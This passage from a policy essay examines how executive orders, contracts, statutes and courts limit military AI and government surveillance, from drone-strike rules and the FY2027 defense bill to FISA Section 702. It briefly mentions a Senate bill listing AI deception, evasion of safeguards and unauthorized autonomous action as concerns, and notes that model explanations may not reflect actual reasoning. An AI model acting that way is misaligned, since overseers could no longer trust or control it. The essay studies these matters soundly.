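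If Congress prohibited a particular use by statute, that use would fall into Jackson's third category. A president could still claim that the Constitution gives the commander-in-chief alone the power to decide, but would need a court to accept a much bolder argument than the one Truman lost. Jackson's categories help only when a case reaches a judge, however, and cases about secret analysis of purchased data rarely do.

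### Drone strikes under four sets of rules

The rules for drone strikes outside recognized war zones show how well executive limits survive elections. In May 2013 President Barack Obama required "near certainty" that a strike would hit its intended target without killing or injuring civilians. The target also had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and senior officials from several agencies reviewed proposed operations.

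Trump replaced these rules in October 2017. Targets no longer had to pose an imminent threat, and commanders could order strikes without the same high-level review. President Joe Biden suspended Trump's rules when he took office in January 2021 and issued his own in October 2022. Biden's rules restored much of Obama's approach and generally required the president's approval before a suspect could go on the target list. In early 2025 the second Trump administration loosened the limits again and returned more decisions to commanders.

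Each time the presidency changed parties, the new president replaced the existing rules within about nine months. Congress voted on none of these rules, and each president acted lawfully in replacing them. In Tsebelis's terms, the president was the only veto player, and the president's preferences changed at nearly every election.

The executive could also weaken the rules without changing their text. Obama's 2013 rules applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", and the executive could decide for itself which places counted as such areas. His administration put part of Libya in that category in 2016, and Trump did the same with parts of Yemen and Somalia in early 2017. Commanders there could then follow looser standards, although the 2013 rules formally remained in force.

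The government released most of the 2013 text in 2016, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. It released Trump's 2017 rules in the spring of 2021, again after litigation, when Biden had already suspended them. Voters therefore could not read Trump's rules before the 2020 election.

### The AI memoranda and the new directive

Rules for AI in national security are following a similar course. In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and his administration issued an accompanying framework that listed forbidden uses. For instance, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For other high-risk uses, the framework required agencies to assess the risks and keep people involved. Biden could have asked Congress to enact the list, but he could issue a memorandum without its approval.

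The memorandum stayed in force for more than a year after Trump returned to office. On June 5, 2026, he rescinded and replaced it, along with its "associated guidance", in one sentence of his own memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the new references to constitutional rights as lip service.

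That criticism is a little too harsh. Trump kept requirements for testing and made commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. He also ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, with a classified annex. Those documents may have restored some of the old prohibitions. But a general duty to obey the law is much harder to check than a list of forbidden uses, and nobody outside the government can assess a classified annex.

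A new version of Directive 3000.09 was due by the same 90-day deadline, September 3. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. In late July, while the update was still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposed tighter definitions.

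It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Vincent's December 2 account of the Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention a new directive, although the command would have to work under it. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the revision without announcing it. The law requires Hegseth to explain any change to the defense committees, but not to the public. There is therefore no basis yet for saying whether the Pentagon has weakened or kept the requirement of human judgment.

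Until June the directive had been the best counterexample to the drone strike rules. The Obama administration wrote it, the first Trump administration kept it, and the Biden administration revised it in what the official in charge called "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. An executive rule can evidently last when successive administrations are content with it. The directive had lasted partly because it left them so much room. The same official pointed out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", so no administration had to repeal it to build the weapon it wanted.

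Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that such rules are weak because the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. The notification laws make these changes harder to hide from the defense committees, but they do not give the committees a vote. A committee that objects to a change would need a new statute to block it.

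## Limits written by legislatures

Congress could write any of the executive's rules on military AI into law, or replace them with its own. A statute can forbid a use of AI, allow it on conditions, deny it funding, control which products agencies buy, or merely require officials to report what they have done. These tools differ greatly in strength, and Congress has mostly relied on reporting requirements for military AI.

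### Forbidding a use or allowing it on conditions

Prohibition is the strongest tool. Once Congress has forbidden a use, no contract clause or presidential memorandum can make it lawful, and a president who goes ahead anyway is in Jackson's third category. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, for example, is still in force and makes it a crime to use the army to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it.

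The difficulty for legislatures is defining what to forbid. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, and a simple ban on autonomous weapons would also prohibit ship defenses that have been able to shoot down incoming missiles automatically since the 1980s.

Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by permitting an activity under stated conditions. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 lets police listen to calls while investigating certain serious crimes, but a judge must first find probable cause and find that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. Each order lasts at most 30 days, and a defendant can ask a court to exclude recordings made unlawfully. A similar law could let an agency run a model over purchased location records only to look for a person named in a judge's order. Such a law would also authorize the search, so how much it restrains the agency would depend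 largely on how strict the conditions are.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, but lets member states permit it for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, normally after a court or independent authority has approved. The act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not cover the kinds of use that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

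### Withholding money and controlling purchases

Congress can also restrict an activity without outlawing it by refusing to fund it, because the executive may spend only what Congress has appropriated. Since 2011 Congress has barred the government from spending money to bring detainees from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. President Obama had promised to close the prison, but it was still open when he left office.

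That restriction works well because moving a prisoner takes aircraft, guards and a cell. A new autonomous weapon needs a budget too, so Congress could stop one in the same way. A spending ban on a particular kind of data analysis would be much harder to police, since an agency that already pays for a frontier model can give it another task at almost no extra cost.

Procurement rules control what agencies buy and on what terms. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a study of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, gives two examples. The act for fiscal 2019 effectively banned the government from using the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, and the act for fiscal 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's. These bans exclude suppliers but do not restrict how an agency uses the products it may still buy.

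Congress can also set contract terms. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI systems and make its contractors follow them. Congress could likewise override Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction by prescribing a different clause.

But section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, which leaves much of the decision to officials who already favor speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's January strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." They conclude that Congress may have to check persistently whether the department weighs the two properly.

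### Reports and expiry dates

A reporting duty leaves officials free to act but requires them to report what they do. When the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires it to tell the defense committees which weapon the waiver covers, why the waiver was necessary and how long it should last. According to Lawfare, the section also lets Congress see the department's legal analysis. The notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may add a classified annex. An unclassified notice is valuable because legislators can discuss it with colleagues on other committees and object to it in public.

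In Bovens's terms, such a duty supplies information and an occasion for debate, but any consequences depend on whether a legislator follows up. Section 1535 of the same act created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for much more advanced AI. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 on matters that include guardrails to "maintain appropriate human decision-making". Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had to establish it by April 1, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it had. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee's work could become a formality. They are more encouraged that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth asking for a briefing on the committee, because sustained interest from even one member may keep it a priority for the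 department.

Expiry dates can strengthen or weaken limits on the state, depending on what expires. When Congress puts an end date on a surveillance power, as it has with parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the House, the Senate or the president can end the power by declining to renew it. An end date on a limit weakens it, because any of the three can let it lapse.

Several of Congress's AI provisions have end dates of this less helpful kind. The annual reports on autonomous weapons stop after 2029, and the committee on advanced AI dissolves at the end of 2027. The Pentagon's freedom to use AI has no general expiry date, so if Congress does nothing, the Pentagon can keep using AI with less oversight.

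### Why Rozenshtein prefers Congress

Rozenshtein favors limits set by Congress mainly because a statute can apply to every supplier and survives a change of president. If Congress had enacted Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon could not have escaped them by changing suppliers or downloading an open-weight model, and no president could have withdrawn them alone, as presidents can with the rules for drone strikes.

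Legislation also has a better claim to legitimacy than a contract, since legislators are elected and have to vote in public, but much of the drafting is less open. Six of the seven Senate Armed Services subcommittees that worked on the fiscal 2027 defense bill in June 2026 met in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Some secrecy is reasonable for a bill that deals with classified programs, but it prevents voters from finding out why a protection disappeared from a draft.

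A law addressed to the Department of Defense covers the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, but not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which do much of the government's surveillance inside the country. A defense bill is therefore a good place to regulate weapons but a rather poor one for domestic surveillance.

The larger problem is getting a statute passed. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many of the records they otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Biden administration opposed the bill, and the Senate never voted on it. The ability of several institutions to block legislation would have made this protection hard to repeal, but it also kept the bill from becoming law. Rozenshtein is right that a statute could do things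 a contract cannot, but leaving a question to Congress often means the executive decides it until Congress acts.

Members of Congress who cannot get a vote on their own bill try to attach it to the annual defense bill, because Congress has passed one every year since 1961, as Marcia Smith (2026) writes in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The fiscal 2026 act included nearly two dozen provisions on AI. A yearly bill also partly addresses the complaint that legislation cannot keep up with technology, because Congress can correct a mistake twelve months later, though opponents of a limit can also try to remove it each year.

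### Slow deadlines and undefined terms

Even when Congress acts, it can set very distant deadlines. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess the AI models it uses. The team has until June 2027 to finish a standard assessment method and until January 2028, two years after the act became law, to apply it to the department's major AI systems. Companies release new frontier models many times a year. By contrast, Hegseth gave the department's buyers 180 days to adopt the "any lawful use" clause, and Trump's June memorandum gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing to bring in the most advanced models quickly. The Pentagon will have made many of its decisions about models before it has a method for assessing them.

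Another weakness is the definition of a major system, which covers only systems in operational use with at least 500 users a year. A model that fifty officers used to choose targets would not count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people.

Section 1533 also requires "governance structures" and an assessment of "ultimate use case-based risk" without defining either. Congress had a fair reason to leave out exact standards, which might soon be obsolete and would be hard to change. It also has limited technical expertise, having closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and relies heavily on the Pentagon for facts about the Pentagon's systems. But leaving these terms undefined lets the officials who must follow them decide what they mean, which restores much of the executive discretion the statute was supposed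 to limit.

Legislators can be more specific without setting numerical standards. S. 4656, a pending U.S. Senate bill, follows the broad phrase "materially concerning model behavior" with examples, including deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action. Such a list will miss some dangers, but an official will find it harder to argue that a listed behavior was of no concern.

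### The bills of 2026

A group of bills on military AI, mostly from Democrats, followed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Senators Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, Adam Schiff of California and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York each introduced one. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. On June 8, Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on its Armed Services Committee, introduced the most influential bill.

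Two days later the Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. The Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill, the Arms Control Association reports. The bills differed most clearly on these points:

| Subject | Senate committee text, based on Coons-Reed | Other Democratic bills |
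|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Less specific protections | More specific protections in the other senators' proposals |
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed, with human judgment and formal review | Kelly-Subramanyam supplied substantial parts of the committee's text |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting |

A bipartisan group had already proposed the ban on nuclear launch decisions in 2023. The weapons rules keep the central phrase of the Pentagon's directive. The text needed the consent of both parties and ended up fairly close to existing policy, which is roughly what Tsebelis's theory predicts.

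The result was weakest on surveillance, where new law would have added the most. The Pentagon already had a directive on autonomous weapons, but no statute or comparable public directive addressed what a frontier model can do with purchased records. Amodei had argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, but the committee chose the version that did the least to update that law.

### What the Senate committee's text would change

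The committee's text would require by law "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that commanders and operators be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." Neither phrase specifies how long an officer must examine a proposed target before approving it. An officer who approves fifty targets in an hour is formally responsible for each but may have exercised little judgment about any of them.

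The committee repeated these phrases but also added specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene in what it does, shut it down and take manual control, and the system would have to give them enough data to monitor it. An inspector can check these requirements more easily than the quality of someone's judgment.

The supervision requirement will probably cause the most argument. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. If supervision means a live connection, the text would rule out some of the weapons the Pentagon most wants. If an operator can supervise a weapon by setting its limits before launch, the requirement adds little to the existing directive, which already requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended.

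Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. This could help with Bovens's problem of many hands, because an investigator could compare what a model proposed with what the officer approved. For a conventional program, "logic" can mean the rules it followed. A frontier model can write out reasons for its choice, but researchers have found that such explanations do not always match what produced the answer. A complete record could therefore still leave an investigator unsure why the model picked a particular building.

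A less conspicuous provision, and the part of the text most likely to change the Pentagon's behavior, would write the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law. The Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth's strategy created to speed up AI projects, may waive only requirements that are not in a statute, so it could not waive the review. The Pentagon also could not abolish the review by revising the directive. If Congress also copied the directive's exception for "urgent military need", the deputy secretary could still skip the review, but section 1061 would at least require the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about waivers of the directive.

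Another provision would require systems to comply with the law of war, treaties and "Department of Defense policy". The department can rewrite that policy, a weakness also found in OpenAI's contract.

The text assigns testing to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would check that weapons work under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. An authorization act sets policy but provides no money, so a separate appropriations bill would have to fund the work. Without that money, the office would have to test less thoroughly or delay weapons to meet its new duty, and the Pentagon would press it not to delay.

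The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a defect before it kills someone. Units may be reluctant to report them if a report could end a project or a career, so the repository's value will depend on how the Pentagon treats those who report.

On nuclear weapons, the committee wrote a flat prohibition with no reference to appropriate judgment. It bars AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The ban is clear but narrow. It would not cover a system that wrongly warned a president of incoming missiles, even though the warning could lead to a launch. Biden's 2022 review of nuclear policy had gone further, promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Unlike a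 statutory ban, though, that promise is executive policy, which a later president can change.

In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. A president who fields an autonomous weapon now relies mostly on Congress's silence and on general funding. If the committee's text became law, the president could cite Congress's explicit encouragement, which would move the decision to field the weapon from Jackson's second category toward the first. The committee would regulate lethal autonomous warfare while encouraging more of it, whereas Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon prohibited it.

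Even so, such a statute would serve opponents of these weapons better than no statute if they want to restrain the Pentagon soon. No court is likely to stop it from building the weapons under current law, and the review and the records would be real gains. The case for having no statute is stronger for surveillance, because courts have not settled whether agencies need a warrant to analyze purchased data, and a vague statute could help government lawyers argue that Congress had approved the practice.

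Others wanted Congress to do more. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomed the steps in Congress but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. In the fall, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to include robust rules on safety, ethics and legal duties in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

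The Senate Armed Services Committee had some leverage over the Pentagon because its draft also dealt with a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. In its summary, the committee describes the provision as "permitting the establishment" of the command. Congress could give that permission in exchange for limits on what the command does, although the Pentagon's planners have reduced this leverage by preparing to go ahead without permission.

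### The bill's progress through Congress

The House Armed Services Committee unveiled its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on May 26. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* lists AI among the bill's technology priorities, along with missile defense, cybersecurity and quantum computing. In their *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, the committee's Democrats praised the bill for helping the armed services "innovate and field capabilities faster" while Congress kept its oversight. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after a year of arguments about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers.

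Most of the fight over the bill was unrelated to AI. Democrats blocked the Senate version in mid-July because of the war in Iran. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act. The previous year's defense act had passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20 (Holland & Knight, 2025).

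Limits attached to a bill that Congress feels it must pass can fail because of unrelated disputes. The Republican majority on the Senate committee had accepted rules on autonomous weapons written by Democrats, but a quarrel over the war or voter identification could still defeat them.

Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a text, which the House Armed Services Committee released on December 8. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) runs to 4,110 pages and also covers intelligence agencies, the State Department, water projects and forests. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up on December 9. Few members can have read much of it by then, which weakens the claim that a statute reflects the considered judgment of elected legislators.

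Neither chamber had passed the negotiated text when the committee released it. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a bill to fund the government after December 11, while the House was moving the text and the funding bill separately.

A few sections in the agreement's titles on procurement and research concern autonomous systems, including standards for autonomous defenses against small drones, "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned ships, and a plan for military formations built around drones. No section heading in either title refers to human judgment over the use of force. That is weak evidence about what happened to the Senate committee's rules, because Congress usually legislates on those matters in later titles. In the fiscal 2026 act, it put the notice of weapons waivers in Title X and a group of AI provisions in Title XV. The Congressional Research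 Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the Title XV provisions.

The committee's June 10 text is therefore better evidence of what senators from both parties could accept than of what the law will be. If the final act leaves those rules out, their supporters can try again in the fiscal 2028 bill. The Pentagon should have delivered its report on advanced AI, with proposals for keeping people in charge of decisions, by the time Congress drafts that bill.

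## What American surveillance history shows about each source of limits

Frontier models are too new for anyone to know which limits on them will last. The record of limits on American surveillance goes back to 1945, and companies, presidents, Congress and the courts have all had chances to set them since then. The record includes only programs that somebody exposed, so it probably makes all four look more effective than they were.

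### Telegrams, wiretaps and the 1978 act

During the Second World War, the US Army received copies of international telegrams through censorship. In August 1945 it asked the three main telegraph companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep supplying them. No statute authorized this arrangement, known as Project SHAMROCK, and no judge approved it. The companies worried about its legality and asked the government to protect them. In 1947 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, assured them that they would not be prosecuted, but he could promise this only for the Truman administration. The companies sought the same assurance from his successor in 1949 and apparently never asked again, yet they kept handing over telegrams until 1975.

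The NSA took over the project in 1952. In the 1960s some messages began to arrive on magnetic tape, which let the agency search them by computer for particular names. Other agencies gave the NSA lists that came to include more than a thousand Americans, among them opponents of the Vietnam War. The companies had agreed to hand over paper, and nobody asked for their consent again when computers made the telegrams far more revealing.

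The Supreme Court restricted a different practice, warrantless wiretapping, in 1972, while SHAMROCK was still secret. Prosecutors in Michigan had charged three men with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with bombing a CIA office. The government admitted overhearing this man on wiretaps the attorney general had approved without a warrant. Judge Damon Keith ordered it to disclose the recordings, and the case is known as *Keith* after him. The justices ruled eight to zero that the government needs a warrant to wiretap people for domestic security. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that officials who investigate threats should not alone decide when to invade someone's privacy, particularly since a government can easily mistake its critics for threats. He left open whether the same rule applies to agents of foreign powers.

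Attorney General Elliot Richardson cited *Keith* in October 1973 when he told the NSA to stop passing on information about the Americans on its lists. But the agency kept receiving the telegrams, because nobody in a position to sue knew it was doing so.

In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement. A month later the Senate created a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate the intelligence agencies. Its staff found leads on SHAMROCK that spring, and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, ended the project in May 1975. The committee also found that the CIA had secretly opened letters for twenty years and that the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the committee concluded that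 the executive had consistently watched people for their political views rather than for genuine security reasons. The committee blamed presidents of both parties, as well as Congress for funding the agencies without asking what they did.

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. Before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence, the government must now show a judge probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to hear the government's applications and made it a crime for officials to bypass the rules. The act did not cover foreigners abroad, as the House Intelligence Committee (2023) points out.

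The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government. In its first two decades it approved almost every application, either because the Justice Department prepared them well or because the judges rarely heard anyone argue against them.

### Wiretapping outside the act after 2001

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court orders if it suspected that one party had links to terrorism. The agency also collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages in bulk. The administration considered FISA's procedures too burdensome and argued, among other things, that the commander-in-chief could act despite the statute. This put the program in Jackson's third category, where a president's claim is weakest. But because hardly anyone knew about the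 program, no judge could apply Jackson's test to it.

The first serious resistance came from inside the Justice Department. Jack Goldsmith, who took over its Office of Legal Counsel in 2003, concluded that part of the program had no adequate legal basis. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the program anyway, then gave way when Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other senior officials prepared to resign.

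This is the best American example of a limit that the executive imposed on itself. A few lawyers reviewed a secret wartime program, told President Bush that part of it was unlawful, and got him to stop its bulk collection of internet records. But the public learned nothing, and the collection resumed in July 2004 after the surveillance court approved it under another part of FISA.

The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. The administration then asked the surveillance court to approve the program, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2007 a judge let the government decide whether there was probable cause to link a target to terrorism. In May the court ended that arrangement and required its own approval for each target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap" and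 turned to Congress. In August Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the attorney general authorize surveillance of people abroad for up to a year.

In July 2008 Congress added a longer-lasting version to FISA as Section 702. Congress had a sound reason to update the law, because many foreign targets by then used American internet services, as the House Intelligence Committee noted. The government could therefore need a court order to read an email between two foreigners just because it passed through California. The 2008 law also required court orders for targeting Americans abroad, which FISA had not. Still, Congress had learned of a program that violated FISA, and it responded by making much of the program legal.

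The new law also shielded the telephone companies that had helped. About forty lawsuits were pending against them, and judges now had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received written assurance that the program was lawful. Supporters argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency, which was probably true of most of them. But the immunity ended the lawsuits most likely to produce a ruling on the program, and it gave companies less reason to insist on a court order next time.

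### Bulk phone records and the meaning of "relevant"

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 allowed the FBI to obtain business records with an order from the surveillance court. Congress later specified that the records must be "relevant" to an authorized investigation. In 2006 the government persuaded the court that the phone records of nearly everyone in the country were relevant, arguing that the NSA could find unknown connections only by searching all of them. The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The court did not write an opinion explaining this interpretation until August 2013.

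Members of the intelligence committees knew about it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned in the Senate that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. He had information and could debate it behind closed doors, but he could not impose consequences.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists an order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The leak informed voters and also made a court challenge possible. *Clapper*, the challenge to Section 702, had failed a few months earlier for lack of proof that the government had intercepted anyone's calls. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now show that the government had its records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in its favor and held that Section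 215 had never authorized the program.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a month later. It ended bulk collection under Section 215 by requiring the government to name a particular person, account or other narrow search term. The act also required the government to publish significant opinions of the surveillance court, at least in summary, and let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy. Congress was under pressure to act partly because Section 215 had an expiry date and had lapsed the day before. The NSA gave up the narrower replacement program in 2019, after technical faults had brought in records it had no right to receive.

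### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

Unlike a traditional wiretap, Section 702 surveillance does not require a judge to approve each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court procedures each year. Once the court approves them, the agencies choose foreigners abroad whom they expect to have useful intelligence, and direct American companies to hand over those people's communications. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

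An American who emails one of these targets has that email collected too. Analysts can later search the collection with an American's name, phone number or email address, without a warrant. The FBI can search only a small part of it, covering about 3 percent of targets, but its searches have caused the most trouble because it also investigates crimes at home. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026) gives the yearly totals:

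| Reporting year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures count distinct search terms, so one person with several email addresses can appear several times, while a term that agents used repeatedly appears once. The steepest fall, about 96 percent in a year, came after the FBI changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. Before that, the software included the data in every search unless the user opted out, and many agents did not realize they were searching it. The drop suggests that the default setting mattered more than any legal rule.

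Other searches were deliberate. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) lists searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In each case, agents lacked specific reasons to expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

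Justice Department lawyers found most of these violations by auditing the FBI. They reported them to the surveillance court, whose rules require the department to disclose every breach it discovers. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In 2021 it called the problems "substantial and persistent". The court demanded changes but kept approving the program once the government revised its procedures. The FBI's compliance improved after 2021, when it adopted stricter approval rules, better training and penalties for repeated mistakes.

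### The 2024 renewal and the filter tool

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, and in April 2024 Congress renewed it for two years. An amendment requiring a warrant to read Americans' communications failed in the House by one vote, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. Congress instead wrote many of the FBI's new internal rules into law. A supervisor or attorney must approve each search for an American, and political appointees may not help approve sensitive ones. The Justice Department must audit every search.

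The same act widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. They now include almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. In testimony to Congress, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors a warrant rule, criticized the "dizzying range" of organizations covered (Goitein, 2026). Officials promised to use the wider definition narrowly and reported that they had done so, but a later administration could break that promise without changing the law.

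At first the new rules for searches seemed to work. The inspector general found that most of the remaining violations were clerical errors, such as typing mistakes, but warned that one year of evidence could not show that the change would last. Some FBI officials worried that agents afraid of making a mistake were no longer running searches needed for finding threats.

In August 2024, the Justice Department learned of an "advanced filter function" in an FBI system. An agent looking at a foreign target's messages could pick an American from a list of the target's contacts and read what the two had written to each other. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so it had not counted, approved or audited these uses. It switched the tool off only in early 2025. Just Security points out that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown.

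The filter shows how officials can treat a software feature as falling outside a legal definition. The statute defines a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve information. An agent who picks a name from a menu has plainly used a term, but FBI officials read the definition to exclude this. A frontier model would make the definition harder to apply, because an analyst could ask it to summarize everything suspicious in a target's correspondence without entering an American's name.

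CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read messages it already lawfully holds, just as an FBI agent can look at a tax return the government already has. It adds that the surveillance court has held four times that searching the data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A federal trial court in New York disagreed in *United States v. Hasbajrami* and became the first to require a warrant for such searches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. CSIS's argument is good only if possessing the messages settles what the government may do with them. The same argument is used for letting agencies analyze purchased data, and it becomes less convincing as the tools for analysis improve.

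### An oversight board without members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs from inside the executive branch, but Congress designed it to be independent. No more than three of its five members can be from the same party. In its 2014 report on phone records, the board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize bulk collection, which no appeals court had yet ruled. It also found no investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference.

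In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one Republican, two members short of a quorum. Two of the dismissed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. The statute does not expressly protect members from removal, but in 2007 Congress deleted a line saying that they served at the president's pleasure. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that Congress meant to protect them and that the removals were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling in July while it considered the government's appeal.

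The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still published a favorable study of Section 702 in April 2026, the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*. It found that 98.5 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans in the first months after the 2024 act followed the rules. It also found that searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The report lists one board member and explains that no board with a quorum voted on it. The staff may well have reached the same findings with a full board, but no Democratic member was there to question them or publish a dissent.

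### How Section 702 expired

Congress had until April 20, 2026 to renew Section 702 again. Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes, but House votes on that and on a five-year renewal both failed, and Congress extended the law for ten days, as reported in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate did not agree to it. Congress moved the deadline to June 12 with a second short extension.

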